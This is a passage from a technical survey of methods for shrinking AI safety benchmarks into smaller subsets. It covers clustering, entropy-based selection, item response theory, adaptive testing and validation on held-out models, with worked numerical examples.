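Anchor Points groups items that get similar responses and keeps one item from each group. In the binary version by Spagliardi and colleagues, the distance between two items is 1 minus the correlation of their columns of model responses. Identical columns have a distance of 0, unrelated ones 1 and opposite ones 2. The K-medoids procedure searches for k items, called medoids, that minimize the total distance from every item to its nearest medoid. It starts with a provisional set and swaps medoids for other items as long as a swap reduces the total. Each medoid's response is weighted in proportion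 to the number of items in its group.

With k = 3, the best medoids in the example are item 4, item 7 and any one of the three identical items. If the procedure keeps item 1, its group also includes the other two identical items and items 5 and 6, which each have a correlation of 0.71 with item 1. Item 1 therefore gets a weight of 5/7, and the other two medoids get 1/7 each.

| Items used | P | Q | R | S | T | U | Average error |
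|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 100% | 86% | 71% | 29% | 14% | 0% | none |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14 points |
| 1, 4 and 7, weighted | 100% | 86% | 86% | 14% | 14% | 0% | 5 points |

Unlike weights based on the chance of selection, these weights rely on the assumption that new models will treat the items in a group alike. The errors for R and S show that this isn't quite true even of the calibration models. Unanimous items need separate treatment, because the correlation of a column that never varies is undefined. If the evaluator drops them before clustering, the weighted score estimates the safety rate on the remaining items only.

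The original Anchor Points method compares the probabilities that models give to the correct answer. Vivek and colleagues first convert each probability q to log(q/(1 − q)), because a scale with fixed ends at 0 and 1 distorts straight-line relationships. They used 10 calibration models to choose items from six language-understanding tests, used those items to rank 77 other models, and repeated this 100 times. They compared each ranking with the full ranking using Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models keep their order. Averaged over subsets of 1 to 30 items, the correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.53 for random items.

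The advantage shrinks as the subset grows. Vivek and colleagues found that the correlation levelled off as the subset approached 100 items, and that anchor points could do worse than random selection when the subset was large. The anchor points also represented a small group of items badly, regardless of the subset's size or the random starting point. Vivek and colleagues warn that minority parts of a dataset may be left out. In a safety test, these could be the items that cover a rare harm.

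The best 20 medoids may not all be among the best 30, so an evaluator who wants to lengthen the test may have to discard items already in use, whereas a list sorted by entropy can be extended without dropping any. On safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues found both binary adaptations less reliable at small sizes than methods based on item response theory.

Rubinstein and colleagues disagree that redundancy is a problem, arguing that diversity among questions is "not essential" as long as the models' responses are diverse. When they took equal numbers of disputed questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, rank agreement fell slightly, from 0.987 to 0.978. Similar items also have some use in noisy data, because averaging over them reduces the effect of chance responses. But the theoretical argument for DISCO is a proof about single items: for a randomly picked model and with no two models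 tied, an item's divergence equals the information its answer gives about the full score. It doesn't establish how much a second item adds to the first, and in the invented matrix item 2 adds nothing to item 1.

Variety in subject matter is also a poor substitute for variety in responses. Vivek and colleagues tried clustering items by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With a general-purpose encoder, the average correlation was 0.33, far below that of random selection. In a separate analysis of six MMLU subjects, high school and college physics questions shared the most vocabulary, yet models often responded to them differently.

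In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues likewise warn that deleting items with similar content can remove some that distinguish models well. They cluster items by properties fitted to the models' responses and keep one item per cluster. On five capability tests, the subset's plain score differed from the full score by 2.7% on average. Their method uses the particular answer each model chose, so a matrix of zeros and ones is not enough.

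### Adding harmfulness and diversity

Some developers use disagreement between models to build new benchmarks from large collections of generated prompts. They aim for a test that separates models widely and covers many harms, and they have no established ranking to preserve. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, VLSafetyBencher, for models that accept both images and text. It produces a benchmark of 4,000 image-question pairs from about 300,000 images.

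It scores each candidate item on three criteria:

- Separability is the binary entropy of the share of models that respond harmfully.
- Harmfulness is the average probability, over several models and at least three judges, that the response is harmful.
- Diversity is the average of two quantities: how much the item would even out the harm categories in the subset, and how far its embedding is from that of the nearest item already chosen.

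The total is 0.5 × separability + 0.3 × harmfulness + 0.2 × diversity. Zhu and colleagues found these weights by trying a grid of values. The program starts with an empty subset, adds the candidate with the highest total, recalculates diversity for the remaining candidates, and repeats until the subset has 4,000 items.

The harmfulness term shifts the choice away from even splits. If we take harmfulness to be the share f of models that fail, the first two terms add up to 0.5 × H(f) + 0.3 × f. This sum is highest at f = 0.60, so the formula ranks an item that 60% of models fail above one that 50% fail.

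The category part of the diversity term has little effect once the subset is large, because one more item hardly changes the overall mix. Suppose the subset has 1,000 items spread evenly over five of six categories, with none in the sixth. Adding the first item from the missing category improves the total by only about 0.0004. An item from a category already covered could make up for that with 0.0007 more separability. Unlike stratified sampling, the formula therefore doesn't guarantee that every category is covered. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a higher weight on diversity made little difference.

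Zhu and colleagues claim that their procedure reaches a global optimum, but choosing the best item at each step doesn't guarantee this when an item's score depends on earlier choices. Suppose three items from one category have combined separability and harmfulness scores of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.58. The best-scoring item is 0.3 away from each of the others, which are 0.6 apart, and distance has a weight of 0.1 in the total. To select two items, the procedure takes the best-scoring item first and ends with a total of 1.21, although the other two items together would have scored 1.22.

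Zhu and colleagues compare VLSafetyBencher with five other benchmarks, using attack success rates. The gap between the most and least safe models was 70 points, against at most 54 on the others, and the average deviation from the mean was 15.0 points, against 6.7 to 8.3. Without the selection step, the gap fell to 40 points and the deviation to 5.2. These results show that selection widens the spread between models, as the formula is designed to do, but a wider spread doesn't make the ranking more accurate. Selecting items moved Models A and B from 4 points apart to 50 without any new responses. Zhu and colleagues also note that the makers of the other benchmarks didn't optimize for these measures.

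SSPBench Safety is a text benchmark that QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, regenerates periodically. Its developers run each candidate prompt on a panel of models and discard prompts that all the models refuse or all comply with. They also discard prompts that closely resemble those in existing benchmarks. Since the discarded prompts have no chance of selection, weighting the remaining prompts can't convert a model's score into a safety rate for all the prompts generated.

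The developers also use a leave-one-out analysis to estimate how much each prompt would shift the ranking of models. QCRI gives no formula for it, but the usual method is to rank the models with and without the item and measure the change. Removing one item changes the difference between two models' totals by at most one, so only models that are tied or nearly tied can change places. If two models pass 920 and 880 of 1,000 items, removing any single item leaves their order unchanged, even if it is one of the 60 that only the better model passes. The measure therefore favours items that decide near ties, and some of those items may be influential only by chance.

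The final step scores each prompt on a weighted combination of quality, difficulty, novelty and separability. The selector then takes high-scoring prompts but enforces a minimum embedding distance between any two of them. This rule excludes a near-duplicate whatever its score, whereas VLSafetyBencher can still admit one that scores well enough on the other criteria. However, two prompts with very different wording can still separate the same models.

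*SSP-Bench* (2026) appears to describe the same system and gives more of the mathematics. Its objective is a weighted sum of difficulty, separability, diversity and novelty, with the largest weight, 5.0, on separability. Difficulty is the share of models that fail an item. Diversity is the smallest distance between any two items in the subset, so one pair of near-duplicates lowers the value for the whole subset. Novelty is the average distance from each chosen item to its nearest neighbour in a fixed reference set.

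The overall quality score in *SSP-Bench* combines stability (Stab) and discrimination (Disc):

Q = 2 × Stab × Disc / (Stab + Disc)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. For example, a stability of 0.9 and a discrimination of 0.1 give a Q of 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.5. QCRI, which developed the benchmark, describes the finished version as "small, hard, novel, and diverse", but its description includes no results to support this.

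## Choosing items with item response theory

An item that the safer half of the models pass has the same entropy as one that a random half pass, but only the first helps rank the models. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human examinations, can distinguish the two. It estimates each model's safety and each item's properties together from the response matrix. An evaluator can then use these estimates to choose a fixed subset or pick items one at a time for each model.

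### The two-parameter model

IRT describes each language model by one number, its latent safety ability θ. In the two-parameter version, each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of responding safely. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of a safe response by e^a, which is about 7.4 for a = 2 and 1.65 for a = 0.5. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Statisticians usually set the scale by assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a model at θ = 0 is about average for the calibration group.

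Since the matrix contains only zeros and ones, a fitting program has to estimate the abilities and the item properties together. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) starts from rough values and alternates between improving the abilities and improving the item properties, holding the other set fixed each time, until the values settle. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed bell curve of abilities while estimating the items. Spagliardi and colleagues use variational inference, a faster approximation.

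Fisher information measures how much one response narrows the estimate of a model's ability. The log-probability of a response x (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) is x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P), and its slope with respect to θ is a(x − P). The slope averages zero, because x equals P on average. Its variance is the information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Here are three items and a model with an ability of 0:

| Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Chance of a safe response | Information |
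|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.0625 |
| 2 | −3 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

The items with b = 0 would both split a typical group of models about evenly, so they have the same entropy, but it takes sixteen items with a = 0.5 to provide as much information as one with a = 2. The item with b = −3 discriminates as sharply as the one in the top row, but only among much less safe models. A model at 0 is almost certain to pass it, so a hundred such items would provide about as much information as the one in the top row.

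If a model's responses to different items are independent once its ability is known, the information from each item can be summed. *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong post, explains that this total sets a bound on the variance of the ability estimate. The standard error is therefore about 1/√(total information), so four items like the one in the top row give a standard error of about 0.5.

Items with high discrimination give little information about models whose ability is far from the item's difficulty. An item's information peaks at a²/4, where a is its discrimination and ability equals difficulty, but the peak becomes narrower as a grows. For a model 1.5 units away from the item's difficulty, an item with a = 4 gives information of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for an item with a = 1.

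### Ability and the safety rate

Two models can have the same safety rate but different estimated abilities. Suppose a test has two items, both with difficulty b = 0, one with discrimination a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. Each model passes one item and fails the other. Under the usual assumption about how abilities are distributed, the model that passes the more discriminating item gets an estimated ability of 0.37 and the other gets −0.37, because a model's responses affect its estimate only through the total discrimination of the items it passed. *Position* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores mean, warns that such differences are easily misread when evaluators don't say which definition of ability they are using.

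The ability scale also magnifies small differences in safety rate near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, the 67 models with safety rates above 95% have abilities from 1.19 to 6.06, and Spagliardi and colleagues take this as evidence that IRT separates models with nearly equal raw scores. But part of the spread comes from the scale itself. If all 1,000 items had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, a model with one failure would have an ability 1.6 units higher than a model with five. Near the middle of the range, four extra failures would lower a model's ability by less than 0.02. A wide ability gap between two very safe models can therefore come from very few responses.

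The formula assumes that a sufficiently able model is nearly certain to respond safely and a sufficiently weak one nearly certain not to. That doesn't suit every safety test. WMDP has four options per question, and the safe response is a wrong answer, so a model that knows no biology and guesses is safe only 75% of the time. The three-parameter version of IRT adds a lower limit to the probability of passing an item, and the four-parameter version also adds an upper limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested these versions on eight benchmarks, which didn't include WMDP. They found that, after a penalty for the extra parameters, the lower limit improved the fit only on HarmBench. They suggest that a lenient judge may pass some responses to an item whatever the model's ability. The upper limit didn't improve the fit on any of the eight benchmarks.

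### Three ways to build a static subset

Spagliardi and colleagues test three methods that use the fitted items and the abilities of the calibration models.

The simplest selection method adds up each item's information over all calibration models and keeps the k items with the highest totals. It favours items suited to the most crowded part of the ability range, even if the subset already measures the models there well.

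The greedy method adds items one at a time. At each step it takes the item that most reduces the summed standard errors of the calibration models:

sum over models of 1/√(information from the items chosen so far)

Because of the square root, the first unit of information about a model reduces its standard error far more than the fifth does. The method therefore moves on to models that the subset still measures badly.

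The quota method sorts the items into four equal groups by difficulty, visits the groups in turn, and applies the greedy rule within each. The subset then covers the pool's whole range of difficulty.

An invented pool of forty items shows how the methods differ. All have a discrimination of 2, and there are ten at each of the difficulties −3, −1.5, 0 and 3. Of the ten calibration models, eight have an ability of 0 and two have an ability of 3. Each method chooses four items, and the last three columns give the resulting standard errors:

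| Method | Difficulties chosen | Eight models at 0 | Two models at 3 | A new model at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total information | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| Greedy | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 5.81 |
| Greedy with quotas | −3, −1.5, 0, 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Choosing items by total information measures the eight typical models best but provides almost no information about the two safest. The greedy method corrects this but measures the eight slightly less precisely. It can still choose items that measure a new model poorly if that model is unlike every calibration model, because it minimizes errors only for the calibration models. It also never revisits an earlier choice, so it may miss the best combination.

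The quotas protect against surprises at either end of the range, but every calibration model is likely to pass half the items in this subset. Even more of the subset could be wasted on a saturated benchmark, where nearly all the items are easy and even the hardest quarter may be too easy for the safest models.

All three methods count each item as new information, even if it rewords one already in the subset. Responses to reworded items tend to agree, which can also inflate the items' fitted discriminations and make them more likely to be chosen together. The methods also ignore harm categories, so the chosen items may vary in difficulty but all concern the same harm. An evaluator who needs every category covered has to add that rule separately.

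### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test chooses items for one model at a time. It starts with a provisional estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the item with the most information at that ability, records whether the response was safe, updates the estimate, and repeats. Educational researchers have used this approach, called computerized adaptive testing, since at least the 1980s.

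The update combines the responses with a prior, an assumption about the model's ability before the test begins. Spagliardi and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The new estimate is the most probable ability given the prior and the responses so far, which is the value of θ that satisfies

−θ + sum of a(x − P) = 0

The term −θ comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards 0. Without it, a model that responded safely to the first item would get an infinite ability estimate, because a higher θ always makes a safe response more likely.

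Suppose the first item has a = 2 and b = 0, and the model responds safely. The equation becomes 2(1 − σ(2θ)) − θ = 0. The program solves it by Newton's method, starting at θ = 0. Each step divides the left side by 1 plus the total information and adds the result to θ. At θ = 0 the left side is 2 × (1 − 0.5) − 0 = 1 and the divisor is 1 + 1 = 2, so the first step moves θ to 0.50. There the left side is 0.038 and the divisor is 1.79, so the second step moves θ to 0.52, where it settles. An unsafe response would have given θ = −0.52.

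The test now looks for the item with the most information at 0.52. An item with a = 2 and b = 0.5 gives 1.00. One with a = 3 and b = 1.5 gives only 0.43, despite its higher discrimination, because this model would almost certainly fail it. Suppose the model gets the item at 0.5 and responds unsafely:

| Item given | Response | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1.00 |
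| a = 2, b = 0 | Safe | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| a = 2, b = 0.5 | Unsafe | 0.16 | 0.59 |

The standard error here is 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 under the square root comes from the prior. The test can stop after a fixed number of items, as in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, or when the standard error falls below a chosen value. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 10.1. Even if every item is perfectly matched to the model, that takes at least 11 items with a = 2, or at least 41 with a = 1.

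An adaptive test also depends on the pool having items of the right difficulty. If a model's ability is 5 and the hardest item has discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 2, that item provides Fisher information of only 0.01. The test will keep selecting the best items available, but they will reveal very little about the model's ability.

### Origins in capability testing

Both static and adaptive selection were used in tests of what models can do before they were used in safety tests. In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues introduced tinyBenchmarks, which fits an IRT model to leaderboard results, including those for MMLU, and uses a small set of anchor items to estimate a model's score on the full benchmark. This works because, once a model's ability is known, the IRT formula gives its chance of passing each item it didn't take. In the invented pool of forty items, a model with an ability of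 0 should pass 61% and a model with an ability of 3 should pass 87%. An evaluator can therefore estimate the safety rate on the full pool from a short test of only hard items, provided the formula holds for the easy ones.

Hofmann and colleagues combined IRT with adaptive testing in Fluid Benchmarking (2025), and Spagliardi and colleagues follow its procedure with few changes. They leave out one part, which checks the ability estimates against models' accuracy on other benchmarks. They argue that this check makes little sense for safety, because different benchmarks concern different harms and don't measure a single common competence.

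### Adaptive test or static subset

With a static subset, every model takes the same items, so anyone can compare their raw safety rates without knowing IRT. Raw rates from an adaptive test are almost useless for comparing models, because the test picks items that each model has an even chance of passing. A very safe model and a very unsafe one may both pass about half.

Only the ability estimates are comparable, and they depend on the item parameters. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a survey of the statistical methods, explains that an examiner can estimate ability from any subset of the items as long as the item parameters are accurate. Inaccurate parameters affect static subsets and adaptive tests differently. If an item's fitted difficulty is too high, models that pass it get too much credit. Every model takes that item in a static subset, so much of the error cancels when two models are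 compared. In an adaptive test, the error may affect only one of the two models being compared.

A static subset is also easier to reuse. A developer can publish the list, add it to an existing test script, collect all the responses at once and grade them later. An adaptive test needs the whole pool and its fitted parameters, and it can't choose the next item until a judge has graded the previous response. The delay is small with an automatic judge, but it makes human grading impractical.

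An adaptive test needs fewer items than a static subset for the same precision, especially for models far from the average. In the invented pool, a model with an ability of −3 would soon get the items at −3, which the greedy static subset leaves out. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive tests when saving items and preserving the ranking matter most, and static subsets when ease of use and comparability matter most.

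Both designs require calibration. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that estimating the difficulty of each question requires responses from a large number of test takers. Spagliardi and colleagues' response matrix for HarmBench has 77 models and 400 items, or 30,800 responses. A 25-item test needs 375 fewer responses per model than the full set, so an evaluator who had to collect that matrix would have to test 83 more models before the short test saved as many responses as calibration used. When the item pool is large and the test is short, the number of later models needed is roughly the number of calibration models.

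### Too few models for so many items

The main objection to using IRT here is that there are too few models to estimate the item parameters. A school examination may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, while a safety benchmark has hundreds or thousands of items and at most a couple of hundred models. In the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, SafetyBench has 11,435 items and 29 models, ten of which they hold out in each trial. They therefore estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from 19 binary scores, which makes 22,870 parameters in total.

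Querying the same models again reduces the noise in each cell of the matrix, but the precision of the item parameters depends mainly on the number of distinct models, as Takayama and Shimizu emphasize. They also warn that related models may not count as independent test takers. They propose using the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which carries more information than a zero or a one. In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding models with only right-or-wrong answers. Closed models and free-text responses usually rule out this method for safety tests.

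Discrimination is particularly hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that when an item divides the models perfectly, with every model above some ability passing and every model below it failing, a steeper curve always fits better, so the fitted discrimination grows without limit. Perfect divisions can easily arise by chance on safety tests because many items have only one or two failures. Suppose 1,000 items each have a single failure among 29 models, and the failures fall on models at random. The failure will belong to the least safe model in about 34 of these items. Those items will divide the models perfectly and so will appear, by chance, to be the most discriminating in the pool.

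Selection then makes the error worse, because it favors items with the highest fitted discriminations, and information depends on the square of discrimination. Suppose a pool has 400 items, all with a true discrimination of 1. Fitting adds random error to each, so that the logarithms of the fitted values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 25 items with the highest fitted values will average about 2.7. For a model whose ability equals the items' difficulty, the evaluator would calculate a standard error of 0.14 from those 25 items, but the true standard error would be at least 0.40.

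Evaluators can reduce this problem with priors on the item parameters. The software that Spagliardi and colleagues use assumes by default that the logarithm of discrimination follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose an item divides the models perfectly, and the two nearest models are half a unit on either side of its difficulty. Raising the discrimination, a, from 2 to 10 increases the log-probability of those two models' responses by 0.6 but lowers the log of the prior by 4.0. The fitted value therefore stays moderate unless many other responses support a steep curve.

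Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much priors help. They randomly split their models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and calculated how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept, no priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
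| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The retention figures without priors, 28% and 38%, are very low. In the hypothetical pool of identical items, the top 25 would keep 41% of their fitted discrimination when refitted on new models, even though they are no better than the rest. The lower figures are therefore no evidence that the chosen items discriminate better than average.

The improvement with priors is harder to interpret, because a prior pulls extreme values towards the middle in both halves, which raises retention even if it doesn't help identify better items. A prior strong enough to make all the discriminations equal would give 100% retention. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the fitted values unchanged, so these priors weren't that strong. The test is also somewhat harsh, because each half contains only half of the models, and the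 full group should give steadier estimates. Better evidence comes from models left out of the fitting, where the chosen items generally predicted full scores more accurately than random items did.

An adaptive test whose items have a fitted discrimination of 2 should need 11 items to bring the standard error down to 0.3. If the items' true discrimination is only 68% of the fitted value, those 11 items leave the standard error at 0.41, and reaching 0.3 takes 22 items. If it is 28%, reaching 0.3 takes 129 items.

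The doubts about individual items also apply to the spread of discriminations within a benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, as a rough guide to how much adaptive selection can save. A wide spread should mean that a few items carry most of the information. The coefficient ranges from 0.46 on SimpleSafetyTests to 0.97 on WMDP. But the imaginary pool of identical items would have a coefficient of 0.53 from fitting error alone, and the two benchmarks with the highest values, WMDP and SafetyBench, are also the ones with only 29 models. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since AIR-Bench has nearly as high a value (0.92) with 82 models.

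Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined the problem by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They generated artificial response matrices from the item parameters and ability distributions of six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values that each fitting program should recover. They compared four tools: marginal maximum likelihood, variational inference, Markov chain Monte Carlo (a slower sampling method), and a neural network of the kind proposed by Zhou, Huang and colleagues in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. Over 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

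Safety data may have both problems. Spagliardi and colleagues calibrate on 19 to 72 models with variational inference, which can handle large matrices. On one of their six benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team, most models score near the maximum. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use more models, up to 192, and fit each benchmark separately, which keeps the calculation manageable. The simulations show that a program can finish normally and return plausible numbers that are far from the truth, but they don't show that either set of results is wrong.

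### Equal or unequal discriminations

If discriminations are hard to estimate, an evaluator could give every item the same one. This version, called the Rasch or one-parameter model, leaves only a difficulty to estimate for each item. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, uses it in a case study on three datasets.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions using 81 models' responses to 398 HarmBench items. They fitted each version to a random 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest, repeating this for five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual response), so lower is better. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% every time would score about 0.63.

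| One-dimensional version | Parameters | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal discrimination | 479 | 0.330 |
| Two-parameter | 877 | 0.470 |
| Three-parameter | 1,275 | 0.322 |

Letting discriminations vary made the predictions much worse, probably because the fitting failed. Stewart and colleagues report the AIC of each version, which is −2 times the log-likelihood on the fitted responses plus 2 for each parameter. Subtracting the penalty leaves about 16,200 for equal discrimination and 24,050 for the two-parameter version, where lower means a closer fit. The two-parameter version can reproduce the other exactly by setting all its discriminations to the same value, so its best fit can't be worse. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because an overfitted model does well on the data used to fit it. Stewart and colleagues kept the best of twenty random starts for each split,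 but that doesn't seem to have been enough to find a good fit.

Two further results from the same study support this reading. When they removed the 100 items that ask for copyrighted text, the two-parameter version scored 0.293 on the remaining items. When they modelled separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer context and copyright requests, varying the discriminations improved the log-loss slightly, from 0.263 to 0.258. The 0.470 is still a useful warning, because Stewart and colleagues used the same software as Spagliardi and colleagues, with different settings. Spagliardi and colleagues report that their fit reproduces each item's pass rate closely, but they checked this on the responses used for fitting and didn't compare it with an equal-discrimination fit. That comparison takes little work and would reveal this kind of failure.

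Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude the opposite about equal discrimination. They used a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether twice the gain in log-likelihood from letting discriminations vary is larger than chance would produce. They rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10^−109. For HarmBench, their figures imply a statistic of about 1,207, whereas equal discriminations should give a value near 296, the number of items. The exact p-values may be inaccurate, because the standard theory behind them assumes many more test takers than parameters, and there are only about 170 models. But a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance alone.

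Whether the gain is worth the extra parameters depends on the penalty. AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter, or 592 in total for HarmBench, and AIC favours unequal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. BIC's penalty per parameter is the logarithm of the number of models, about 5.1. For HarmBench this totals about 1,511, more than the gain of 1,207, and BIC favours equal discriminations on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute BIC's result to the size of its penalty and note that fitted discriminations vary roughly tenfold within each benchmark. They add that equal discriminations would remove the weighting that their selection method relies on. However, noise also makes estimates vary, and the method's reliance on unequal discriminations is not evidence that the items have them.

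The evidence on both sides is compatible. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the discriminations differ at all, and they very probably do. Choosing 25 items requires knowing which ones have the highest discriminations, and a group of models can be large enough to show that items differ but too small to identify the best ones. Priors are a compromise between the two versions, because an item keeps a high discrimination estimate only if its responses provide enough evidence for it.

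An evaluator with only a few dozen models has good reason to prefer strong priors or equal discriminations. With equal discriminations, the information formula reduces to a constant times P(1 − P), so choosing items by total information gives nearly the same list as ranking them by entropy. The greedy method and adaptive tests still have an advantage over entropy, because they can match items to models by difficulty. But an adaptive test needs to be much longer if it can't identify sharply discriminating items. To reach a standard error of 0.3, it needs at least 41 items if every discrimination is 1, compared with 11 if it can find enough items with a discrimination of 2.

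## How a subset is checked against the full benchmark

The information formula predicts how precise a subset should be, but that prediction depends on how accurate the fitted item parameters are. A more direct check is to take models that were not used to choose the items, score them on both the subset and the full pool, and compare the results.

### The procedure

An evaluator who has a full response matrix can run the check without querying any model again:

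1. Split the models at random into calibration models and held-out models.
2. Choose the items using only the calibration models. Fit any formula that converts subset scores to safety rates on the same models.
3. Score each held-out model on the subset and on the full pool, and measure the agreement.
4. Draw many random subsets of the same size, score the held-out models on them in the same way, and measure the agreement again.
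5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new splits, and report the average and the spread.

A handful of splits can give a misleading result. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compares several ways of choosing items on capability tests, mostly with 300 calibration models and 50 held-out models per split. One measure is the smallest accuracy gap at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. For 50 random questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 academic questions, ten splits gave 5.6 points with a margin of error of 3.4, while a hundred splits gave 6.6 with a margin of 0.9.

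Adding more splits doesn't make up for having too few models. Fifty splits of 30 models reuse the same 30 rows of the matrix, so the spread across splits understates how much the result would change with a different group of models.

The procedure tests a method of choosing items, not the final list. Evaluators usually choose that list afterwards using all the models, which leaves no held-out models to test it on. This matters more if the method picks very different items each time, so Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, also measure how consistently each method chooses items. On one set of science questions, Anchor Points chose such different subsets in different splits that its predictions fell into two separate clusters.

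### Choosing and testing on the same models

Suppose 20 models respond to 400 items by tossing a coin, so their full scores differ only by luck. An evaluator picks the 25 items that correlate best with the full scores. By chance, each of these items will correlate at about 0.5 with the full scores, and the combined 25-item score will correlate at about 0.94 with them for the same 20 models. For new coin-tossing models, the expected correlation is only 0.25, and even that arises only because the 25 items are part of the full test.

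In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford course project, Katupputhur Ramprasath chose 28 of 565 MMLU questions by Fisher information. The subset's ranking of 91 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, compared with 0.78 for random questions. The protocol has no held-out models, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 0.78 to 0.96 would remain on new ones. Selection alone can produce a high correlation. If every answer in a matrix of that size were a coin toss, picking the 28 best-correlated items would still give about 0.8. The real questions clearly carry information, since random ones reached 0.78.

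Information from held-out models can also leak when an evaluator tries several subset sizes or settings and reports the one that did best on those models. Bowyer and colleagues tried seven values of one setting in their method and appear to have chosen the best using the same experiments that compare the method with others, which may make it look slightly better than it is.

Such choices should use only the calibration models. For example, one of Bowyer and colleagues' baselines draws 10,000 random subsets, fits a regression for each on 75% of the calibration models, and keeps the subset with the lowest error on the other 25%. It then refits the regression on all the calibration models before using the held-out models.

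### Related models on both sides of the split

Developers often release a model in several sizes and versions, and other groups fine-tune it. These siblings tend to refuse the same requests, so a held-out model may be nearly a copy of one in the calibration group, the models the evaluator used to choose the items. If the evaluator holds out a random quarter of the models, a held-out model with three siblings has at least one of them in the calibration group about 98% of the time.

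The remedy is to put all of a family's models in either the calibration group or the held-out group. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) split the models on HELM by organization, so all of OpenAI's models, for example, were in the same group. Bowyer and colleagues had results for some models at several temperatures (a setting that controls how random the responses are), and they kept all versions of a model together. When they held out whole families, the gap between the best methods narrowed, although their own method generally stayed ahead. Some of its advantage in ordinary splits may therefore depend on having models from the same family in the calibration group.

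Splitting by developer can still put related models on both sides of the split, because one company may build on another's open model. It also leaves fewer independent groups, so the result depends heavily on which developers are held out.

The right split depends on how the evaluator will use the subset. A developer who wants to compare checkpoints of a familiar model will be testing close relatives of the calibration models, so siblings on both sides make the test realistic. For an auditor who expects models from unfamiliar developers, the same split is too easy. (A split by release date tests whether the subset still works on newer models.)

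An evaluator can also deliberately hold out unusual models. Maia Polo and colleagues tested their subsets on 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology or finance. Subsets chosen by clustering the raw right-or-wrong responses were less accurate on these models, while subsets chosen with IRT lost little accuracy.

### A fair random baseline

Published comparisons don't always give random items the same score correction as chosen ones. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) scores its random baseline with a plain average, while its own method and the IRT method it is compared with both combine the item scores with predictions for the items the model didn't take. Maia Polo and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same IRT correction to random and chosen items.

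A regression can also predict a model's full score from its responses to the random items. Bowyer and colleagues fit one on the calibration models and then apply it to the held-out models. Yauney and colleagues cite Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who found that random sampling with a regression was competitive with other methods at 50 items.

A baseline can also lose because of the way the test is set up. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues gave models 50 random questions and used the results to predict their responses to 50 others. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a question the model passes gets a higher predicted probability than one it fails. IRT averaged 0.78 and the plain average score 0.5, which they interpret as evidence that average scores don't generalize. But the average score predicts the same probability for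 every question, so its AUC for any one model is always 0.5. The experiment shows that knowing how difficult questions are helps predict individual responses, but not that IRT ranks models better.

If the chosen subset has a fixed number of items from each harm category, the random subsets need the same quotas. Otherwise the evaluator can't distinguish the effect of the quotas from that of the selection method.

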